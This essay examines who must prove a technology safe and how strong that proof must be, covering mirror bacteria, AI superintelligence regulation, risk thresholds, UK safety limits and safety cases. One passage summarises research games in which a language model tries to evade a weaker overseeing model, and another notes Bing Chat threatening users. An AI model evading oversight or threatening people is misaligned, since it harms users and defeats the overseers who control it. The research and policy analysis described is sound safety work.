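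Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, argued in the journal Science that nobody should. The 38 authors included researchers who had long hoped to create such bacteria, and most of the group had initially doubted that they could be a major danger. Their argument has several steps:

1. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules. In experiments, mirror proteins resisted being cut into the fragments that immune cells display, and didn't reliably trigger antibodies.
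2. Ordinary bacteria regularly get through the skin, gut and lungs, and the immune system clears them. It might fail to clear mirror bacteria, which could then multiply until they killed their host.
3. The viruses that infect bacteria couldn't infect mirror ones, and many predators might be unable to eat them.
4. They would find food. Many bacteria, including *E. coli*, can grow on nutrients that have no left- or right-handed form, and engineers could enable mirror bacteria to use ordinary glucose.

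Adamala and colleagues could not rule out that mirror organisms would cause lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. They recommended that nobody create such organisms "unless compelling evidence emerges" that they would not pose extraordinary dangers.

Adamala and colleagues also explained why the usual safeguards would not be enough. Scientists could make the bacteria depend on a nutrient that doesn't exist in nature, but the bacteria might evolve out of this dependence. Even if they didn't, removing the safeguard or copying the method without it would be comparatively easy. Mirror antibiotics might protect some people and crops, but nobody could spread them through every ecosystem. In terms of the four claims about a dam, they doubt that adequate measures exist once the bacteria are loose, and they want people to act while prevention is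 still possible.

The gains from mirror bacteria would be small. Mirror molecules may make good drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, but chemists can make them without mirror bacteria. Adamala and colleagues therefore recommended no new restrictions on most research into mirror molecules, and would restrict only a few steps close to creating a living mirror cell, such as making a full mirror genome.

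Lawyers distinguish the burden of producing some evidence from the burden of persuading the court. The warning about mirror bacteria followed a similar two-stage rule. *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, in The Straits Times, notes that the warning came with a 299-page technical report. Those who issued the warning presented this evidence before asking anyone who wants to build mirror bacteria to show that the bacteria are safe. Requiring evidence first answers the complaint that shifting the burden would let any invented fear stop research.

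The burden may be hard to meet because the most direct test would require the organism itself. But Adamala and colleagues suggest studying how mirror molecules interact with immune systems, which does not require building a bacterium. The results could strengthen or weaken the case that mirror bacteria are dangerous. KZ24's *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a Russian-language news report, mentions that British scientific advisers have raised a doubt: the reversed structure might help a bacterium evade the immune system but also interfere with some of the ways bacteria infect cells.

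Support for the proposal has since grown. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium on creating mirror cells, and two funders, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy, said they would not pay for such work, according to ECOticias. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed an international code of conduct and voluntary commitments, which could lead to stronger government action. In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers warned that laboratories had already built several mirror parts, including enzymes that copy mirror genetic material. No research group is known to be trying to create mirror organisms, and experts think creating one would take another 10 to 30 years (Ireland, 2026, *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*).

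Scientists are placing the burden of proof on would-be developers of mirror bacteria at an unusually easy time, when no company sells the bacteria and no country depends on them. Voluntary commitments may be enough for now, but they won't bind somebody who wants to do harm. Supporters of the proposal argue in Think Global Health that scientists' self-restraint has to become lasting policy.

### Asking AI developers for proof

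Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, makes a similar demand about advanced AI. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020) and a 2024 book, he argues that nobody has shown that people can control an AI far more capable than themselves, and that those who say it is possible should have to prove it. He thinks nobody should build such an AI without that proof.

He also argues that full control is impossible. Suppose an AI obeys every command, and a person orders it to disobey. If it obeys that order, it has disobeyed, and if it doesn't, it has disobeyed too. The puzzle shows that no machine can follow every possible order, but not that a machine can't be kept within a tolerable level of risk. Similarly, Häfele's conclusion that the risk from a reactor never reaches zero doesn't show that reactors are unmanageable.

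Yampolskiy's demand for proof that people can control AI works better as a rule about who must supply the evidence than as an argument that AI is uncontrollable, since a lack of proof doesn't show that control is impossible. The demand is also stricter than the drug rules. A drug company submits trials, and officials decide whether they are good enough, but the company doesn't prove that its drug is harmless.

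On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published the Statement on Superintelligence, as Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported. Superintelligence here means AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing it until the public strongly supports the project and scientists broadly agree that it "will be done safely and controllably". More than 50,000 people had signed by the time Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* covered it.

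The signatories don't all describe the call for a prohibition in the same way. In Asia Times, one of them calls it an unequivocal demand for a global ban. Another, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, says that it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). Both descriptions fit a ban that ends when somebody shows that the technology is safe. Such a ban puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to build the technology, just as a drug is banned until its maker has shown that it is safe.

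The words "will be done" make the Statement's condition harder to meet than it looks. Yampolskiy asks for proof that control is possible. The Statement also requires scientists to agree that developers will actually control the technology, and scientists who understand the technology may have no special knowledge of what developers will do.

The institute's president, Max Tegmark, defended the Statement against Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, in a debate published as The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*. Tegmark argued that AI companies should have to satisfy independent experts before release, as drug companies do. He said a law could require this without defining superintelligence, by listing the harms that society won't accept, such as helping terrorists make biological weapons, and leaving each company to show that its system won't cause them.

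Ball replied that nobody can prove a negative. He said aviation regulators ask a manufacturer for specific facts, such as whether the metal in a turbine meets a technical standard, rather than for proof that its aircraft won't crash. Tegmark largely agreed, and said the government mainly wants to know things like how many hours an aircraft flies on average between failures.

The slogan that you can't prove a negative is weaker than Ball's example, since drug trials do give good evidence that a drug lacks common side effects. But the turbine standards are useful because engineers know from long experience which facts about an aircraft make it safe. Nobody has that experience with superintelligence, so regulators would find it hard to write equivalent standards.

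Ball's more serious objection is that developers could not show that superintelligence is safe without building at least large parts of it. If the law let only one approved group do this research, that group would have a monopoly, perhaps a global one, which he considers dangerous in itself. Columbia's engineers were in a similar position when they had to prove that the wing was damaged without being allowed to photograph it. The comparison supports permitting safety research on weaker systems. It gives less support to building superintelligence itself, because if that is the only way to find out whether it is catastrophic, doing so may cause the catastrophe.

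Gardiner's conditions also fit superintelligence less well than mirror bacteria, because the possible gains from superintelligence are large. Ball expects that by about 2030 there may be systems that solve the outstanding problems of mathematics and speed up much of science without being dangerous in the way Tegmark fears, and he worries that a ban would stop them. Supporters of the Statement answer that people can get most of the benefits from AI tools built for specific purposes. The case for placing the burden on developers weakens the more the extra capability would add, which is partly a factual question.

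### Evidence before regulation

Many researchers and politicians want the burden to stay with those who propose to regulate. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers of the most expensive AI models take precautions against catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, saying the state's approach had to rest on empirical evidence and science. Martin Casado, an investor at Andreessen Horowitz, argued that governments should depart from existing rules only once they understand AI's marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond that of ordinary computer systems. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that estimates of the risk from AGI mean little because no past data exist to check them against.

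This position is reasonable because a law based on a mistaken picture of the danger can burden harmless products, miss harmful ones and be difficult to repeal. Ball went further in an interview with Robert Wiblin, saying that government in a democracy is "sort of meant to be reactive". Reacting works well for harms like those of the early pesticides, which people could notice and correct, but it fails for a harm that nobody can undo.

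*A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), by Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors, makes the most careful version of this argument. It calls for a high standard of evidence only for "highly committal" policies, along with more research, monitoring and reporting of incidents. It is hard to decide what governments should do before the evidence arrives, a problem the International AI Safety Report calls the evidence dilemma.

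*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that the demand for evidence can prevent people from getting it. AI companies hold much of the relevant information and choose what to publish. After Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat threatened some users in February 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Other dangers go unrecorded because they are hard to measure in a laboratory or have never happened before. A regulator who waits for published evidence will therefore neglect some risks for reasons unrelated to their size.

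Casper and colleagues also compare the demand for more evidence with the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries' old defence that the science was too uncertain to justify action. They print three quotations side by side and only afterwards identify the sources, which are a doctor speaking about tobacco in 1965, a 2024 letter about SB 1047 and a 1990 paper about climate change. The quotations are hard to tell apart, but their similarity doesn't show that the recent demand is dishonest. A company would probably ask for more evidence whether its product was harmful or harmless, so the request is weak evidence either way. Casper and colleagues also point out that five of *A Path*'s seventeen authors had undisclosed ties to companies that regulation might affect. That is a reason to read the article more carefully, but it doesn't refute it.

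Their best argument distinguishes substantive rules, which govern what developers may do, from process rules, which govern how they do it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement to print nutrition facts on the packet is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that limited understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules. But they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these produce the missing evidence at a fairly low cost. They list fifteen aims, including registration of the largest models, independent risk assessments, reports of serious incidents and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, the United Kingdom had fulfilled only one of these as of February 2025, by setting up an institute to study AI risks.

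OSHA made the same distinction when it required medical surveillance in the cottonseed mills but set no new limit on the dust. Photographs of Columbia's wing would have been another cheap way to learn more. Casper and colleagues are a little too quick to call the costs negligible, since paperwork is harder for small companies than for large ones, but their thresholds would mostly exempt small companies.

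The distinction also narrows the dispute. Bommasani and his co-authors ask for strong evidence only before highly committal policies, which most of the fifteen aims are not. The prohibition in the Statement on Superintelligence is highly committal, and Casper and colleagues' argument gives it little support. Defenders of the prohibition have to argue, as Adamala and colleagues did for mirror bacteria, that the possible harm is too large and permanent to wait for.

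In September 2025, a year after his veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which consists mostly of process rules. It requires the largest AI developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. A developer can comply fully without knowing whether its next system will stay under control, and the law doesn't require it to stop if it can't find out.

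## How strong the evidence must be: the standard of proof

Courts treat the question of how much evidence is enough as separate from the question of who must produce it. In a civil case, the claimant usually has to show only that a claim is more likely true than not. A criminal prosecutor has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, because a wrongful conviction is usually worse than a wrong award of damages. Someone who says a technology will stay under control because nobody has proved otherwise is holding the people who warn about it to a very high standard of proof.

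### Inductive risk

In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) argued that scientists can't avoid setting a standard of proof. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how serious a mistake would be. In his example, we need much more confidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Judging how serious a mistake would be is a moral judgement, so he concluded that scientists make moral judgements as part of their scientific work.

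The 5 per cent threshold used in the rule of three is a choice of this kind. Rudner quotes a statistics textbook's remark that there is "nothing sacred" about it.

Another philosopher, Carl Hempel, called the chance of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one "inductive risk". He thought values were relevant to how much evidence to demand, but were not themselves evidence. For example, the fact that a poisoned drug would kill children doesn't make the drug more likely to be poisoned.

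In 1956 Richard Jeffrey replied that scientists should report the probabilities of hypotheses, rather than accept or reject them, and let other people decide what to do. A batch of polio vaccine might go to children or to animals, and no single standard of proof suits both uses. If the scientist reports only the probability that the batch contains live virus, a doctor and a vet can each apply their own standard.

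Rudner had already answered this objection by arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 1 per cent has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 1 per cent, and must have decided that the evidence for that hypothesis was strong enough. His argument is not very convincing as a point of logic, because a scientist can be 99 per cent confident of something without first accepting a second hypothesis about her own confidence.

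In practice Rudner has a better case, because scientists make many yes-or-no decisions before they have a probability to report. Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, notes that philosophers could not completely exclude values even from the part of science that weighs evidence, as they had hoped to. In an earlier paper she described a study of dioxin in which different pathologists counted different numbers of tumours on the same slides of rats' livers. A pathologist who counts the doubtful cases will miss fewer cancers but raise more false alarms. An official who later reads the estimated cancer risk can't tell from it how the pathologist treated those cases.

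In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele defends Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise governments, partly by considering the format in which they have to report. Suppose an engineer thinks a dam has a 1 to 10 per cent chance of failing, but the official form offers only "unlikely" and "very unlikely". She has to choose which way to round, and if she understates the risk, people could die.

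Jeffrey's advice is still a good default. The town can set its own standard of proof if engineers report their probabilities and list the doubtful choices behind them. Engineers who report only that the dam is "safe" have already set that standard for the town, perhaps without noticing.

### The simplest threshold

Suppose a technology brings a benefit *B* if all goes well and a loss *L* if it ends in disaster, both compared with doing without it. If *p* is the probability of disaster, the average result of going ahead is $(1-p)B - pL$. This is better than nothing only if

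$$p < \frac{B}{B+L}$$

For the untested chemicals, the loss is nine times the benefit, so the formula gives 1/(1 + 9), or 10 per cent, the same answer as counting them gave.

It also shows what the bare argument from ignorance assumes. Suppose "proved" means 95 per cent certain. A government that allows a technology until somebody proves it will end in disaster is then using a threshold of 95 per cent, which makes sense only if the benefit is 19 times as large as the loss. A product that can do little harm, such as a new belt buckle, might meet that condition, but a technology whose failure would be a catastrophe can't.

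If the loss is 10,000 times the benefit, the probability of disaster must be below 1 in 10,001. The last column of the table shows how many trials without a failure would support that claim with 95 per cent confidence, based on the reasoning behind the rule of three.

| Loss compared with benefit | Go ahead only if the chance of disaster is below | Trials without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 5 |
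| 9 times | 10% | 29 |
| 100 times | about 1% | about 300 |
| 10,000 times | about 0.01% | about 30,000 |
| 1,000,000 times | about 0.0001% | about 3 million |

Strictly, the formula uses the probability of disaster, not an upper bound on it. By Laplace's rule, that probability drops below 1 in 10,001 after 10,000 trials instead of 30,000. The two numbers differ by a factor of three, but even the smaller is more than 400 times the 24 flights that preceded Challenger's last.

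For a catastrophe, the trials have to be simulations or tests of parts, because full trials could cause one. If the true chance of disaster in each trial were 1 in 10,001, 30,000 full trials would have a 95 per cent chance of causing at least one disaster.

### Where the formula breaks down

*L* is hard to estimate when the loss is permanent. Kent roughly estimated it for the destruction of the Earth. If ten billion people at a time could live on the planet for another billion years, and each lived for 100 years, the loss would be 10¹⁷ lives, which is ten million times the present population. Counting those lives makes the acceptable probability ten million times smaller. Kent concedes that this is controversial, since people who never exist cannot lose anything.

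If the loss is infinite, the threshold is zero, and the formula rules out any option with any chance of causing that loss. The alternatives usually carry some chance of it too, so the formula no longer helps anyone choose.

Even with finite losses, averages may not capture everything that matters. A 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 1,000 people and a 1 in 10 chance of killing 10 both come to one expected death, but Hansson (2005), in *The Epistemology of Technological Risk*, points out that there can be moral reasons to treat one as more serious than the other. Kent thinks a disaster that kills 1,000 people is at least 1,000 times as bad as one that kills a single person. On that view, if *L* simply counts deaths, the formula sets the threshold too high for catastrophes.

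The formula also adds up gains and losses regardless of who gets them. As Hansson says, it matters whether I expose myself or somebody else to danger to make a fortune. Suppose a dam's operator would gain £10 million by postponing repairs, and a failure would do £100 billion of damage. Counting everybody's losses, the operator should postpone the repairs only if that adds less than about 1 in 10,000 to the chance of failure. But if the operator is a company that can lose at most the £100 million it owns, its own threshold is 10/110, or about 9 per cent. The company could therefore stay within its own threshold while running a risk about 900 times too high when everybody's losses are counted.

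Finally, the formula compares going ahead now with never going ahead, but often it is also possible to delay and do more research. Suppose again that the loss is 10,000 times the benefit, and that the chance of disaster is 1 in 20,000, well below the threshold. Going ahead is worth about half of *B* on average. Now suppose that a year of research would reveal for certain whether the technology is dangerous, and that the delay would reduce the benefit by a tenth. Waiting is then worth about 0.9*B* on average, so it is much better than going ahead now, even though the risk is below the threshold.

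Kent made this point about the Brookhaven collider. He thought that more theoretical work, perhaps with some cautious early experiments, could almost certainly have greatly reduced the upper bound on the risk before the full experiment ran. But waiting is only worthwhile if somebody uses the time to learn something. And delaying a life-saving drug by a year may lose far more than a tenth of its benefit.

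### Limits that regulators use

Regulators rarely calculate *B* and *L* for each case, and many set fixed limits instead. In Britain these limits grew out of the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. A recommendation by the inquiry's head, Sir Frank Layfield, led HSE, the workplace-safety regulator, to publish a document in 1988 comparing nuclear risks with others and explaining how the industry controlled them. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, from 2001, extended the approach beyond the nuclear industry. ONR, the present nuclear regulator, still describes it as central to its framework.

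In *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues describe the three regions into which analysts usually divide risk. The highest risks are unacceptable, and the lowest are broadly acceptable. A risk in between is tolerable only if it is "as low as reasonably practicable", which means that the operator must keep reducing it until the cost of a further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the gain in safety.

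HSE suggests an upper limit of a 1 in 1,000 chance of death a year for a worker, and 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public who has the risk imposed on them. Below about 1 in a million a year, it considers the risk broadly acceptable. For a single accident that kills 50 people or more, it suggests an upper limit of 1 in 5,000 a year.

The dam that would fail in a 1 in 1,000 year flood is over both limits. If the operator strengthened it until the chance of failure was 1 in 20,000 a year, it would be below both upper limits, but with 5,000 people in the town that still means an average of one death every four years. A second spillway that halved the remaining risk would save about six lives over 50 years. If officials value each life at £2 million, those lives are worth about £12.5 million, so the operator would clearly have to build the spillway if it cost £10 million. It would probably have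 to build it at £20 million too, because that cost isn't grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

This system solves some of the formula's problems. The limit on each individual's risk protects people below the dam however much everyone else gains from it, and an operator can't stop improving safety just because it has met the limit. *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks* adds that the three categories apply even to risks that nobody can quantify. But HSE wrote its figures for accidents at factories and power stations, and they are hard to extend to the whole world.

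Kent tried this with British rules on radioactive waste, which in effect limited the chance of killing about five people to 1 in a million a year. For a catastrophe that kills six billion people, keeping the expected number of deaths the same gives a limit of about 10⁻¹⁵ a year. If we do the same with HSE's limit for accidents that kill 50 people, we get about 10⁻¹² a year, which is a thousand times looser even though both calculations start from official British rules.

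Kent also describes the "asteroid test", a rule that people at CERN and Brookhaven discussed. Under this rule, an artificial risk of extinction is acceptable if it is smaller than the risk of an asteroid wiping out humanity, which may be about 1 in a billion a year. Kent isn't persuaded, because an industry that killed 10,000 people a year couldn't excuse itself by saying that far more people die naturally, and because people may be able to deflect asteroids.

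| Limit | What it covers | Highest acceptable chance |
|---|---|---|
| HSE, upper limit for the public | One person's death | 1 in 10,000 a year |
| HSE, large accidents | 50 or more deaths at one site | 1 in 5,000 a year |
| Asteroid test | Human extinction | 1 in 10⁹ a year |
| Kent, scaled from radiation rules | Everyone alive | 1 in 10¹⁵ a year |
| Kent, counting future lives | Everyone alive and their descendants | 1 in 10²² a year |

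One objection to the standards in the last two rows is that they would stop all progress. Kent called this objection defeatist, because nobody had seriously tried to find out how far research could lower the bounds. A harder problem is that no record of trials could support such figures, and few calculations could, because the chance that a calculation is flawed is far larger than 10⁻¹⁵.

### Compton's limit and the Compton constant

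In his 1953 paper, Rudner wondered how improbable a runaway chain reaction had to be before the Manhattan Project scientists would go ahead, and whether they had ever considered the question in that form. Six years later, the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Arthur Compton that seemed to answer him. According to Kent, Compton told her that he had decided not to proceed if the chance of a global catastrophe was greater than three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower.

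The physicists who studied whether a bomb could ignite the air had not calculated any such probability. When Kent asked Hans Bethe about the figure in 2000, Bethe suggested through an intermediary that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head", and called it "far, far too large". But Compton apparently never corrected the interview, so Kent infers that Compton considered about three in a million the highest risk the project could justify.

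In the formula, a threshold of three in a million means the loss is about 330,000 times the benefit. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, it also means about 7,000 expected deaths. Someone who thought the bomb would shorten the war might accept that number if they counted only people then alive, but the same limit would look reckless if they also counted future generations, as Kent does.

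*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) names the "Compton constant" after this limit, but gives the limit as 3 × 10⁻⁵, ten times Kent's figure. The constant is roughly the probability that people will lose control of a highly advanced AI. Max Tegmark, a co-author, told the Guardian in May 2025 that companies should calculate it instead of just saying they feel good about their plans.

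The paper's results also fall well short of such a calculation. Engels and colleagues had language models play four games in which one model tries to get past another that is overseeing it. They estimated how often a weaker model could successfully oversee one that was 400 points stronger on the Elo scale, which is used to rate chess players. It succeeded 51.7 per cent of the time in a debating game and between 9 and 14 per cent of the time in the other three. These aren't estimates of the Compton constant because, as Engels and colleagues acknowledge, the games are very different from a real escape. To convert them, somebody would have to know how often a failure of oversight leads to disaster. Even if it were only 1 time in 1,000, the debating game's failure rate would imply a risk of about 1 in 2,000, which is 160 times Compton's limit.

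The name "constant" is slightly misleading, since the probability depends on what people do. A calculated probability can serve as a standard of proof only if somebody has set a limit in advance, because a company that has already seen its result can always choose a limit that it meets. Engels and colleagues mention an American limit for nuclear reactors, which requires the probability of core damage to be below 1 in 10,000 a year. There is no agreed equivalent for AI. Kent advised agreeing on limits before anybody proposes a risky experiment, and involving experts who have no stake in it.

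### When a mere possibility deserves weight

Thresholds this low might seem to let anyone stop anything by describing a disaster it could conceivably cause. Crease (2016), in *Unknown unknowns*, responds to a writer who thought the Large Hadron Collider might destroy the world in some way that physicists hadn't thought of. Crease compares this reasoning to saying "You never know!" after shooting a suspect who showed no sign of ill intent.

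*Great Uncertainty About Small Things* (Hansson 2005) gives an example in which almost the same words are good advice. A visitor to an arms factory puts a newly made pistol to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun. Somebody tells him not to, because you never know, it could be loaded. There is no reason to think it is, but he should obviously listen. He loses only a moment's amusement by putting the pistol down, so even a tiny chance of a bullet is too much. Caution is harder to justify in the case of the suspect, because shooting him is itself an irreversible harm.

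Crease would rely only on "established" probabilities, those based on sound principles and observed frequencies, as with coin tosses and lotteries. He calls all others "fictive" and thinks it would be folly to act on them. He is right that people can invent a fictive probability for anything, even, in his example, for the chance that writing poetry drives people to mass murder. But his rule wouldn't save the visitor with the pistol, and it gives no guidance about anything people do for the first time.

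Hansson calls an argument that rests only on what could happen a "mere possibility argument". People use such arguments for technologies as well as against them, for example when they say we must develop nanotechnology because it could cure cancer. He proposes two tests.

The first test is to look for an opposite effect that is equally plausible and important. Critics of nanotechnology warned that armies might attack with insect-sized flying robots, but armies could also use these robots to gather intelligence, which might make war less likely. The mere possibility of an attack is therefore not decisive. The second test is to ask whether the same thing could just as easily happen without the technology. Nanotechnology might widen the gap between rich and poor countries, but so might almost any useful invention, so this is not a reason to stop nanotechnology in particular.

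Hansson also lists four considerations for deciding when to take unknown dangers seriously:

1. Asymmetry. Building a bridge between Sweden and Denmark might somehow lead to a nuclear war, but so might not building it. Releasing a new species of earthworm that would replace the common one is much more uncertain than not releasing it.
2. Novelty. Unknown dangers come mainly from things nobody has tried. Particle colliders are less novel than they look, because cosmic rays have already produced similar collisions.
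3. Limits in space and time. Unknown effects matter less if they can't spread far or last long.
4. Interference with complex systems, such as the atmosphere or an ecosystem, which people may be unable to restore.

Hansson treats asymmetry as necessary but not sufficient. Mirror bacteria do badly on all four counts, which partly explains why the warning about them persuaded so many biologists, though the warning also rested on specific evidence. Advanced AI is novel, and its effects could spread everywhere. Whether it meets the asymmetry condition is harder to say, because people who want to build it can point to diseases it might cure and wars it might prevent. They would have to show that these benefits are as plausible and as large as the possible disasters.

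Hansson gives a good example of a warning that people were right to ignore. In 1969, a letter in Nature warned that polywater, a supposed new form of water, might turn all the water on Earth into more of itself and kill everything. Polywater would have done badly on all four of Hansson's considerations too. But it didn't exist, and scientists found that out by repeating the experiments that heeding the letter would have stopped. Hansson says that his criteria can only support intuitive judgement, and this case shows why. They help people decide which possibilities to investigate first, but they don't show that any of them is real.

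### When nobody can give a probability

The opposite complaint is that the formula needs a value for *p*, and that some dangers have no usable one. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, say that a forecaster has only three ways to convince a sceptic. The first is to use the frequency of similar past events, but no past event is similar enough to human extinction caused by AI. The second is to calculate from a theory, as astronomers do for asteroids by extrapolating from thousands of small impacts to rare large ones. No such theory exists for AI, where the unknowns concern technological progress and government. The third is personal judgement, which they describe as "feelings dressed up as numbers".

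They support this with the results of a forecasting tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022. The participants spent months trying to persuade each other, but few changed their minds. At the end, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, and a quarter of the experts put it at 12 per cent or more. Among "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting things like elections, the median was 0.38 per cent, and a quarter gave figures too close to zero to see on the graph.

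A good record at predicting other things doesn't help much either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters. One always gives the true probability. The other does the same but never goes below 1 per cent, and so greatly exaggerates very rare dangers. Under the usual scoring rules, it would take something like a hundred million forecasts, or even a trillion, to be reasonably sure from their scores which one was better. Forecasters who are unsure also have a reason to round up, because one common rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who says something is impossible and is then proved wrong.

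Narayanan and Kapoor worry about what governments will do with such numbers. If extinction counts as an almost unlimited loss, even a tiny probability of it makes preventing it the top priority. They compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. They also think a government needs reasons it can explain to the public before it restricts people's freedom, and they don't consider a guess an adequate reason.

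This is a strong case against relying on any single figure, but it doesn't justify treating the risk as zero. Anyone who goes ahead with a technology is acting as though *p* is below *B*/(*B* + *L*), even if they never name a number. If the loss would be 10,000 times the benefit, going ahead implies that the chance of disaster is below 1 in 10,001. Someone who says that no estimate is reliable has no grounds for believing the chance is that low.

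Those who ban a technology and developers who go ahead with it also both owe the public an explanation, because a ban burdens developers and going ahead exposes people to a risk they never agreed to.

A rough range is sometimes enough. If the loss is five times the benefit, the threshold is about 17 per cent, and both groups' medians are well below it. If the loss is 10,000 times the benefit, both medians are far above the threshold. The disagreement between the groups matters most when the loss is about 100 times the benefit, because the threshold is then about 1 per cent, which falls between the two medians. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that both medians may be far too high because the forecasters had so little evidence, but for the same reason the medians may be too low.

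Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help even if the risk is negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development because they think restrictions would probably increase the danger. One reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would increase it, and that governments should also check whether their policies would be good enough if the risk turned out to be high.

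Another reader pointed out that people who quote a probability seldom say what they assume about precautions. Suppose astronomers found an asteroid heading for the Earth and were certain that engineers would deflect it. The probability of an impact would be about zero, but the engineers would still need to deflect it. Similarly, a forecaster may give a low probability of an AI catastrophe because she expects people to work hard to prevent one. If a government relaxes its precautions because of her estimate, the assumption behind the estimate may no longer hold.

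Hansson thinks risk analysts too often behave as if they were at a roulette table, where all the odds are known, when they are really in an unexplored jungle. He calls this the "tuxedo syndrome". People can still take precautions against a danger whose probability they can't estimate. Hansson gives the example of a factory where, according to the calculations, a fire is so unlikely that sprinklers aren't worth the money. He thinks it may be wise to install them anyway, because a fire could start in a way that nobody included in the calculations.

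## Safety cases: arguing that a system is acceptably safe

In several dangerous industries, the operator of a system has to explain in writing why it is safe enough, and someone else then checks the explanation for flaws. Engineers call this document a safety case. The operator has to state how much risk is acceptable and defend the claim that the system is safe enough, rather than rely on the fact that nobody has proved it dangerous.

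The British Ministry of Defence, quoted in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by a body of evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. The setting matters because a machine that is safe in a factory may not be safe in a school.

### A safety case for a dough mixer

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the brakes will stop the train in time". Evidence is a test result or other fact that people can trust. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, and it is the easiest part to leave out. Feakins and colleagues found a published AI template that claimed a system posed no risk of a new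 kind of cyberattack and listed evidence directly underneath, without explaining why that evidence would establish the claim.

Suppose a bakery wants to use a large electric mixer, in which a steel hook turns inside a bowl. A guard covers the bowl, and a switch cuts the motor when somebody lifts the guard. The maker states the setting (one mixer, trained adults, bread dough) and a top claim, that the chance of a serious hand injury is below 1 in 1,000 a year. Three smaller claims support it:

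1. Nobody can touch the hook while the guard is down. The widest gap in the guard is narrower than a finger.
2. When the motor cuts out, the hook stops before a hand can reach it. In tests it stopped within 0.4 seconds, and a hand moving at 1.6 metres a second needs 0.5 seconds to cover the 80 centimetres from the guard.
3. The switch nearly always works. Testers lifted the guard 3,000 times without a failure, which by the rule of three supports a failure rate below 1 in 1,000.

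The argument then has to combine these. If bakers forget to turn the mixer off and lift the guard about ten times a year, and a baker whose switch has failed reaches in without noticing one time in 20, the yearly chance of an injury is at most

$$10 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000} \times \frac{1}{20} = \frac{1}{2{,}000}$$

That is half the limit. A reviewer now looks for defeaters, which are reasons why an argument that looks sound might fail. The philosopher John Pollock distinguished reasons to think that a conclusion is false from reasons to think that the evidence doesn't support it, and reviewers mostly look for the second kind. For example, the testers used a new switch in a clean workshop, but flour might jam an old one. The maker can answer this by repeating the tests on switches that have spent two years in bakeries.

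The reviewer also suspects that bakers in a hurry tape a magnet to the switch so that the mixer runs with the guard up. Somebody visits 50 bakeries and finds one that does this. If the switch is out of action on 2 per cent of the occasions when it matters, the chance of an injury rises to about 1 in 95 a year, ten times the limit, although every test result in the case is still correct. The maker could fit a switch that responds only to a coded magnet in the guard. If that cut bypassing to 1 occasion in 2,000, the risk would fall to about 1 in 1,300. The maker should label the 1 in 2,000 as a guess until somebody visits the bakeries again.

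A good safety case records the defeaters along with the answers to them, so that a later reader can see what the maker considered and which doubts remain. Many engineers draw the case as a diagram in a format called Goal Structuring Notation. Feakins and colleagues cite evidence from 2014 that three quarters of British military aircraft had safety cases in this format. They also stress that engineers should start the case when development begins and keep revising it until the system is scrapped.

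### Piper Alpha

Feakins and colleagues date the first formal safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Safety cases became widespread because of a disaster on 6 July 1988 on Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea. Workers started a pump without knowing that an earlier shift had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Gas escaped and exploded, pipelines from neighbouring platforms fed the fire, and 167 people died.

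Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, reported in November 1990 that workers had routinely not followed the platform's permit system, which was supposed to tell each shift what the others had taken apart. A government inspector who visited a few weeks before the disaster had not noticed this, and Cullen thought the inspection too superficial to be much of a test of safety.

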